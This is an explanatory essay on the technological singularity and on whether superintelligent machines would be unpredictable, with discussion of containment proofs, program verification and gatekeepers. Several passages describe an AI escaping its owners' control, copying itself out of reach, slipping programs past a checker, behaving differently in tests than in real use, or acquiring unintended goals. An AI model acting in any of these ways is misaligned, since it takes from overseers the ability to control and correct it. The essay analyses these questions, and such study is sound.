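# Whether Superintelligent Machines Would Be Unpredictable to Their Designers, and the Case For and Against a Technological Singularity

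## What superintelligence, singularity and unpredictability mean

A technological singularity is a supposed point in the future after which machine-driven change would be too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most versions of the idea begin with a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, such a system could presumably build a better one, which could build a better one still, and human forecasts would become unreliable. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have put forward versions of this idea since the 1950s. Skeptics answer that much about such machines would remain predictable, that the self-improvement would slow down, and that technology forecasters have often expected too much too soon.

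Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design better ones. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating until machines far surpass people. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. If each improvement makes possible, on average, 0.9 further improvements of the same size, one initial improvement leads to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process eventually stops. If the average is 1.1 instead, the total keeps growing until physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared this second case to a nuclear chain reaction going critical.

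The loop can run through hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software could drive alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. Delays are shortest in the software loop and longest in the production loop, because expanding production requires building factories.

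An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid could pose one, and so could a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed nobody.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Parts of the idea are older than the word for it. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments.

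The word "singularity" appears in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, a mathematician who did much to shape early computing and died in 1957. In the essay, *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam's account of the conversation is one sentence long and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, so the word may be Ulam's own rather than von Neumann's.

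Both men knew the term from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. An *essential* singularity is an especially bad case, because the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. A little further on, Ulam remarked that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where they already know it, but they cannot extend it to a singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but they fit together rather well as a picture of someone extrapolating from the past and reaching a point where extrapolation fails.

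In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is slightly stricter than the usual modern definition of superintelligence, under which a machine need only surpass humans at almost every task. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it would more likely than not be built before 2000, and expected it to transform society in an "unimaginable" way. Good declined to speculate about how the later machines would work, writing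 "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good also estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times that, for the machine, though he warned that the value could be positive or negative. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but two pages later he allowed that the human race might become redundant.

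The modern use of "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as a "first in-print fling" at the subject. The column compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole, so the metaphor had moved from mathematics to physics. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, explains the comparison by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that at such a point "our ability to predict the future would break down".

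Vinge (1993) set out the idea more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, by any of four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. He wrote that whichever came first would bring a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

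Vinge thought both of his predecessors had fallen short. He inferred from Ulam's sentence that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, technology would bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. In Vinge's view, Good had seen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

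Vinge explained the difficulty of seeing past the singularity partly by distinguishing weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman one differs in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time, would produce any human insight. By this analogy, people trying to imagine strong superhumanity are in the dog's position. Vinge also reported that science-fiction writers, whose work is extrapolation, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is weak evidence, because a novelist's trouble in writing a convincing superhuman character may come mostly from the demands of writing novels.

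Vinge's claim about how unpredictable the world would be after the singularity became weaker over time. In a 1995 remark in *Wired*, included in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) wrote only that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and added that nothing need become infinite. A single sound prediction about the world after superintelligence would refute the 1995 claim, but the 2005 claim could still hold after many such predictions.

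In the same year the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which brought the idea to a wide public. Kurzweil's singularity is a period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His argument rests on trends, above all the exponential growth of computing power, which he extrapolated to predict human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. In his talk, Vinge put Kurzweil among those who expect a soft takeoff, a transition that lasts years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. Vinge found many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one.

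### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The school of accelerating change, whose leading figure is Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up further technological development, so more change is coming than the recent past would suggest. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which make it possible to predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will produce a future different in kind from anything so far. Its strong claim is that knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart, so the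 future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable. The third school, in which Yudkowsky placed both Good and himself, is the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still. Its strong claim is that this process becomes self-sustaining and reaches superintelligence quickly, before physical limits stop it.

The three core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend not to. Yudkowsky gave the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This means guessing what superhuman minds will do, which the strong horizon claim rules out. The forecast also conflicts with the strong explosion claim, because the historical curve reflects the pace of human engineers, and machines that think at electronic speeds would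 not keep to that pace.

Kurzweil's dates have the same problem on a smaller scale. He assumes that the smooth curve continues from 2029 to 2045, although machines would already be at human level and presumably helping to shape it. Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he used trends that people still drive to predict only when the horizon will come. The idea of a horizon is also in tension with the idea of an explosion, because anyone who says that machines will climb rapidly to superintelligence and stop only at the limits of physics is predicting something about what lies beyond the horizon.

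How serious the conflict is depends on how much of the strong claims one wants to keep. Vinge's 2005 wording, "less knowable", is compatible with some forecasting, and Good's paper belongs to two schools at once because it describes both an intelligence explosion and an unimaginable society. But writers still need to state which sense of "singularity" they are using each time. Fast enough technological change would satisfy Kurzweil's definition, while Vinge's requires minds that surpass ours. When several AI executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, the evidence they needed therefore depended on which definition they were using.

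### Four claims that need separate arguments

Discussions of superintelligence often conflate four claims, none of which implies the next: that machines will improve explosively, that nobody can predict their specific actions, that people will lose control of them, and that the result may be catastrophic.

A hypothetical program works on medicines and also rewrites its own code, with each version improving faster than the last. At first it only ranks a fixed list of compounds by a published formula. Its improvement is explosive, but its output is predictable, because a chemist with the formula could work out the ranking beforehand. Then the owners let it invent compounds. No chemist can now predict which molecule it will propose next, but the owners remain in control because the laboratory tests every proposal and can switch the program off. If the program then copies itself onto computers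 the owners cannot reach, and continues to invent and publish good medicines there, the owners have lost control but nobody has been harmed. Concluding that catastrophe would follow requires a further premise about the program's goals or what people will do with its products.

The later claims do not depend on the earlier ones either. A program that never improved itself might still escape human control, and a perfectly obedient one could do terrible damage for a bad owner.

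The early texts differ in how carefully they separate these claims. Turing inferred, with little argument, that machines that outstripped people would take control. Good made human control depend on the machine being docile, and left open whether it would be. Vinge gave an argument, which asks you to imagine that masters who think a million times more slowly than you have locked you in your house. Over some years of your own time, Vinge thought, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, a goal that intelligence alone does not give a machine. Vinge was more tentative about the fourth claim, calling human extinction "one possibility". Vinge also held that even the kindest future would be deeply strange, which asserts the second claim without the fourth.

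### Three senses of "unpredictable"

The second claim hides an ambiguity of its own, because things can be unpredictable for quite different reasons.

Some unpredictable processes are random. A physicist cannot predict when a radioactive atom will decay, however much is known about it, although the half-life of a large sample is known with great precision. Other processes follow fixed rules that are too complex to trace. Ulam's essay gives the example of turbulence, which fascinated von Neumann in the 1930s. The equations of fluid flow contain no chance, but Ulam called the phenomena "baffling analytically", and von Neumann turned to electronic computers hoping to get a feel for them by brute calculation. More computing power helps with this kind of unpredictability, at least for a while.

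The third reason is that the machine is more intelligent than the people observing it. Yudkowsky illustrated the horizon school's reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play chess at its level. Its programmers had written its rules but could not predict its moves, because otherwise they would have been champions themselves.

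Vinge's singularity depends on this third sense. Ulam's is closer to the second, and in a 2005 talk Vinge described it as the notion that progress might become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid". An AI system can be unpredictable in all three ways at once. A chatbot typically picks its words partly by chance, using a network of billions of numbers that nobody can follow by hand, and on some subjects its answers draw on more knowledge than the person asking has.

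Chess shows why the third sense needs separate treatment. A beginner will be bad at guessing the opponent's next move whether the opponent is Deep Blue or a program that picks legal moves at random. Against Deep Blue, though, the beginner can be nearly certain who will win.

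## The argument that designers cannot predict a machine smarter than they are

Programmers lost the ability to foresee their machines' moves long before any machine was smarter than a person. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer.

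An ordinary game-playing program of the time scored each possible move by adding up a few quantities, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they could move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The learning program could also stop playing, review the record of earlier games, and work out which weights best fitted the won games. After ten to twenty hours of this, it played markedly better than its programmer. The programmer had chosen the quantities but not the final weights, and could not foresee the tactics they produced. The program was still clumsy in the endgame, because it followed the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

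Wiener accepted that people could perhaps "sooner or later" understand any machine they were able to build, but he feared that this might be too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Even a factory that isn't clever can cause this if it acts faster than its owner can follow.

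Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* four months later. He wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel was talking about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener about whether anyone can predict it. Someone who writes down the rules of long multiplication has in a sense specified the product of every pair of numbers, but still has to work out 48,611 times 7,907. Turing had admitted in 1950 that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", largely because he did not do enough calculation to know what to expect. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca,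 Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses that remark as its epigraph.

Good (1962) thought it was already becoming less convincing to say that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Programs had begun to prove elementary theorems, and some of the proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of. One proof showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done people a great deal of good. This responds to the claim that learning machines are dangerous, but it does not address whether programmers can foresee what the machines will do.

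### From an unwritable story to a proof

Wiener's warning rests on speed and learning. Vinge made a stronger claim, that intelligence itself makes a machine unpredictable, and he traced it to a rejection letter. He had tried to write something like a story about the first human being with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes the passage and gives Yudkowsky's version of the lesson, which is that a character cannot be much cleverer than its author because the author would have to be that clever to know what the character would think.

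Authors can partly make up for being less intelligent than a character because they have more time and control the story's world. They can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, choose only puzzles they know how to solve, plant the means of solving them in an earlier chapter, and declare that a clever-sounding plan works. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven found that these tricks have limits, and that a mind that is merely faster than the author's is much easier to write than one that is better.

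Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this lesson into a proof. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
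2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof's conclusion is only that nobody can predict *every* decision a superintelligence makes, so one wrong prediction is enough to make it true. Someone could correctly predict 999 of the machine's next 1,000 decisions without contradicting the proof, as long as its superior intelligence showed in the one they missed. Yampolskiy acknowledges that unpredictability does not rule out statistical predictions that beat chance. He writes that it only limits how good they can be, especially for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains, but the proof does not quantify that limit.

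Many decisions are also easy. Anyone can predict what answer a superintelligence will give when it adds two and two, and a weak chess player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Predicting such decisions does not make anyone as smart as the decision-maker. The argument therefore applies only to decisions where superior ability affects the choice.

### Copies, extra time and checking

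The weakest step in the proof is the inference from making the same decisions to being equally smart. Suppose a poor chess player runs a copy of Deep Blue on a second computer, gives it the current position, and reads off its move before the original plays. If both machines follow the same fixed steps, the prediction is perfect. The player can then make all of Deep Blue's moves without having become any better at chess.

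This step would hold if a person's intelligence included whatever that person can do with equipment, but that definition would make superintelligence impossible. A superintelligence would have to be smarter than any person with any equipment, even a person equipped with a copy of it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids the problem by claiming only that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

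Developers more or less run a copy when they test a system before releasing it. This works best when they can give the copy the same inputs that the original will receive. That is easy in chess, where the input is the position of at most 32 pieces. For a machine that trades shares or negotiates contracts, the designers would also have to guess future events, and the copy's behaviour would diverge from the original's as those guesses went wrong. A machine that could tell a test from real use might also behave differently in each.

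A reader's comment below the Arbital entry objects that a person could also find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, and so can do whatever the computer can, only more slowly. The commenter concedes that this would take too long to be feasible. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its thinking. The objection is logically sound, and it shows that the principle needs a time limit. A prediction is useful only if it arrives before the event, which returns the argument to Wiener's bottle factory.

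Designers can sometimes do without a prediction, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Good's programmers would not have thought of the mirror-image proof, but anyone who sees it can confirm it in a minute. Nobody could find the prime factors of a typical 200-digit number by hand, but a patient person could multiply two proposed factors in a day and see whether they give the right number. Yampolskiy's conclusion still holds, since that person did not foresee the factors, but it matters much less because the designers know in advance that any answer they accept will be correct. Checking helps less with a twenty-year economic plan, whose faults may appear only after people have carried it out.

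With these repairs, the proof comes close to Arbital's wording of Vinge's principle, that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Counterexamples are hard to find once the claim is limited to predictions made unaided and in time. The claim covers only exact moves, not the outcome of the game.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

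Vingean uncertainty combines doubt about what a smarter agent will do with confidence that it will reach its goal. Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on both parts. In the Elo system, the standard way of rating chess players, a player whose opponent has a rating *D* points higher has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the gap is 800 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about 0.01. The weaker player can expect one point from a hundred games, perhaps from a single win or from two draws.

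Now suppose that the weaker player guesses each of the opponent's moves before seeing it, with a 0.5 probability of being right each time, regardless of the other guesses. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.5^40, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. The weaker player will almost certainly fail to predict the exact sequence of moves, even though the result of the game is nearly certain. Even a player who guesses right 90% of the time will foresee all 40 moves in only about 1.5% of games.

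The same guesser can still predict roughly how many guesses will be right over a whole game. If each guess has a 0.5 probability of being right, about 20 of the 40 will be, and in roughly 96% of games the number will lie between 14 and 26. Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out this kind of statistical prediction.

Confidence about the result does not come from adding up beliefs about single moves. An article on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, demonstrates this with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about either machine's next move, but a much better chance of beating RandomBlue.

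When Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you infer that the move is probably better than it looks, because Deep Blue rated it above the alternatives. If RandomBlue made the same move, you would infer that the random draw happened to land on a poor one. People rely on this indirect kind of confidence because they cannot follow every line of play to its end, as someone with unlimited computing power could.

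Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. By this measure, rolling a die you know to be fair hardly surprises you, while a strange move by Deep Blue can change your whole opinion of the position. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the machine. This seems too simple, since a much smarter opponent's moves in tic-tac-toe would not surprise anyone who knows the game.

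Vingean uncertainty requires some reason to expect the machine to succeed. In the Elo calculation, that reason is a record of past games. Deep Blue's programmers also knew that the program searched for winning positions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that if an observer can describe the results of an agent's past actions compactly, those results may be its goal, and the observer can expect similar results in future. All of these reasons depend on knowing what the machine is trying to do. If the designers do not know this, they can infer from the machine's competence only that it will probably achieve its goal, whatever that is.

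The problem gets harder when machines design machines. An AI system that builds a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do, just as people do. Even a chess program that decides whether to search for another minute faces a mild form of this problem. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that the program cannot know the steps of that search in advance, but it would not run the search if it predicted that the search would look for losing moves.

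The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a technical paper by two of its researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, on how an agent could reason reliably about its own future versions. In this line of research, the designer tries to prove a general statement about all of the successor's possible actions rather than predict a particular one. For example, it might try to prove that the successor will take an action only after showing that the action serves the goal. LessWrong describes the work as only slowly getting started.

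### Options the observer cannot imagine

The observer's task is easier in chess than usual because the rules fix which moves are possible. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer who knows nothing else can give each a probability of 5%, and those probabilities will be well calibrated in the long run. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of the machine's options. An observer who assigns probabilities to five ways a machine might raise money may have left out the one it uses.

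Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot conceive of all its possible strategies. In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people do not know to form plans that they could not recognise in advance as successful. The entry's example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its home. Its members could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or demonstration, would give them no reason to think the device would cool anything, because they would not know the physics behind it.

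Checking fails in this example because the household cannot recognize the answer even when it has it. But the example depends on nobody switching the device on. With a working air conditioner, the household would notice within an hour that the room was cooler, even without understanding the physics. Strong uncontainability is therefore a limit on foresight, which people can overcome by experiment when a failed experiment does little harm. The limit matters most for actions that cannot be undone.

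Very simple domains are an exception. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent, however intelligent. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and calls it fully controllable. Arbital's entry warns that the exception holds only while the machine acts only within the game. If a machine could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human player, it would be acting in the whole world, where nobody knows the perfect strategy.

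According to the same entry, an AI system that is less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching a region of possibilities that they handle badly. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. A surprise is therefore poor evidence that a machine has become more capable than its designers.

Yampolskiy quotes two arguments that strong uncontainability would be common. The first is that some domains are rich and partly unknown. Human psychology is an example, and the tricks that people have already found for exploiting it were often surprising. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, even though they belonged to the same species as the people who used them.

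The historical argument is weaker than it looks because it compares different amounts of knowledge rather than different levels of intelligence. People in the twentieth century could draw on a thousand more years of experiments. A newly built superintelligence would start with what people had already written down. It might see combinations that everyone had missed, but it would need time and equipment to discover new facts. The comparison fits better once the machine has been doing its own research for a while.

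### What the halting problem implies

Other arguments come from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer program can solve at all. They are mathematically much stronger than Yampolskiy's proof and do not depend on the machine being intelligent.

The basic result, which Turing proved in 1936, is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that such a program, a checker, existed. Somebody could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The second program runs forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When the second program is given its own text, the checker's prediction about it is wrong either way, so no such checker can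 exist.

The contrarian program needs only a few lines of code beyond the checker. It doesn't have to be clever to defeat the prediction, because it reads the prediction first and then does the opposite.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no general procedure can decide which programs have such a property, a result known as Rice's theorem. The theorem covers only behaviour, which is what safety depends on. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a procedure can easily check properties of a program's description, such as its size.

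Alfonseca and colleagues applied these results to superintelligence. They suppose that somebody has a function, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines for every program R and input D whether running R on D would harm humans. For any program T and input I, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then carries out an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm reaches that instruction only if T stops. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I, for any T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

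"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment as stopping a machine when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans and letting it run otherwise. Containment therefore requires Harm, a procedure that decides whether a program will harm humans. To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. It concludes that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. At best, people could make the error rate very small, but never zero.

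A month after publication, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published the main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The paper accepts the theorem but disputes that it has this consequence. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but designers want to know about a particular program, which they can write so that it is easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers have also proved that some programs, including an operating system, work correctly.

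CSER also objects to the assumption about running any program. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, and nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. An ordinary laptop can also in principle run any program, so if that ability were enough, the theorem would imply that nobody can contain a laptop.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They grant that formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that a machine built to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. This may well be true, but the theorem does not prove it. CSER replied that designers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. In practice, however, AI agents now routinely write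 and run new programs, so somebody has to decide which of those programs to allow.

### What a gatekeeper can still do

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper who reads the code of programs submitted by an AI assistant and decides whether each may run. One example program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A student could write this program in ten minutes, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. Since the theorems apply to this program as fully as to a superintelligence, they cannot explain why superintelligence in particular would be unpredictable.

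In this example, seeing the program perform the forbidden action proves it unsafe, but a million steps of good behavior do not prove it safe, because the next step may be the forbidden one. Pérez-Acle proves that watching eventually catches every violation of a prohibition, but that no method can confirm every safe program as safe. For a duty, such as eventually answering every request, no method can identify every program that complies, and none can identify every program that fails to comply.

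The theorems rule out a gatekeeper that judges every program correctly, but they allow a cautious one that refuses any program it cannot prove safe. Such a gatekeeper will refuse some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle shows that a set of rules *n* bits long that never wrongly approves a program must fail to approve some acceptable program of about the same length. Longer sets of rules approve more acceptable programs, but no finite set of this kind approves them all.

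How often this matters depends on who writes the programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some programs designed to defeat the test, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from adversaries and is not typical. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a machine trying to get something past the gatekeeper, because its programs would not be random.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. But they show that designers can start with parts proved to have some property, combine them only in ways that preserve it, and so build an unlimited number of systems that certainly have it.

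A single pass through a standard neural network suits this approach because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations and always stops. In principle, one could verify it by trying every input, but an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, already has about 10^90 possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that requires less computation, in which a second program checks each output and the system replaces any that fails with a harmless default. It is then easy to prove that every output passes the check. The hard part is writing a checker that captures what people want, and a plan like the air conditioner sketch would be difficult for it too.

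A network that runs in a loop may no longer be guaranteed to finish. For example, an agent that keeps calling a language model until the model produces a stop signal might never finish unless its designers limit the number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita argues the opposite. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, although the check may take hopelessly long, but he objects that this result does not carry over once the system modifies itself. He uses Rice's theorem a second time to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will remain safe after its next modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

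That conclusion goes further than the proof. The theorem assumes a way of updating programs that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Designers might choose a way that keeps every safe program safe, for instance by letting the system rewrite everything except an output filter like the one Melo and colleagues describe. As long as the system could not tamper with the filter, its behaviour could keep changing and every version would still satisfy the judge. This does sacrifice generality, as Gumbau Mezquita would call it, but a system can lose some generality and still develop.

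The practical obstacles are probably more serious than the theoretical ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how hard it is to verify the kinds of program that AI developers use. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. For a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, verification can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. CSER, on the other side of the argument, also concedes that a program that is predictable in principle may still be complex enough to have consequences that nobody intended.

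### When the only prediction is to run the program

Real computers have limited memory and do not run for ever, so the halting problem in its strict form does not arise for them. If a rule applies only to a program's first million steps, a checker can always find out whether the program obeys it by running those steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, do nearly as much work as running them to the step limit.

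The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram had a similar idea, which he called computational irreducibility. Some programs have no shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that change colour step by step according to a simple fixed rule. If a machine's behaviour is irreducible, its designers can predict it exactly only by running a copy, and the copy must start earlier or run on a faster computer to finish first.

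Irreducibility applies to the full detail of a process, which people seldom need. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata that were irreducible cell by cell. They found that coarser automata could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these without tracking the small-scale details. Some of the coarser automata were reducible, so the researchers could predict their behaviour without running every step.

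## The argument that much about a superintelligence stays predictable

Someone who cannot predict a superintelligence's individual moves may still be able to predict much about the world it would produce. Several of Vinge's early critics took this view in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of short replies.

### Bostrom, Nielsen and Hanson answer Vinge

In "Singularity and Predictability", the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, argued that superintelligence and very rapid progress might both arrive without making the future unpredictable. He regretted that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. If nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, nobody would have reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. This is a reason to hope that Vinge was wrong, but it isn't evidence that he was. However,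 Bostrom also made some forecasts.

One of Bostrom's predictions was that a superintelligence would expand into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He rejected Vinge's suggestion that the universe looks dead only because alien superintelligences are too weird for us to interact with. His prediction assumes that almost any superintelligence would have a use for more matter and energy, an assumption he argued for only in later work.

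Bostrom also expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, none of them would knowingly pay more for a power station than the electricity was worth to it, whatever it used the electricity for. The argument holds only if there are several superintelligences and too few resources to satisfy them all. Yudkowsky questioned both conditions in the same collection, and Bostrom himself suspected that there might be only one superintelligence.

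Bostrom's most ambitious forecast does not depend on competition. The creators of a superintelligence could influence its values, and its technology would let it make the world conform to them. One would therefore predict the distant future by listing the values that influential people are fairly likely to hold when somebody builds the first superintelligence. For each value, some state of the world would maximize it, and Bostrom expected history to settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis. Even someone who knew the track might not know where it led, because it could be very hard to work out, say, which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure.

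The track hypothesis depends on the creators giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom wrote that unintended values would require "a serious mistake". A superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build such a machine. This argument assumes that makers choose a machine's values, but developers now mostly train AI systems rather than write out the systems' goals, and training can go wrong in small ways. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Without anyone choosing it or making a serious mistake, the agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

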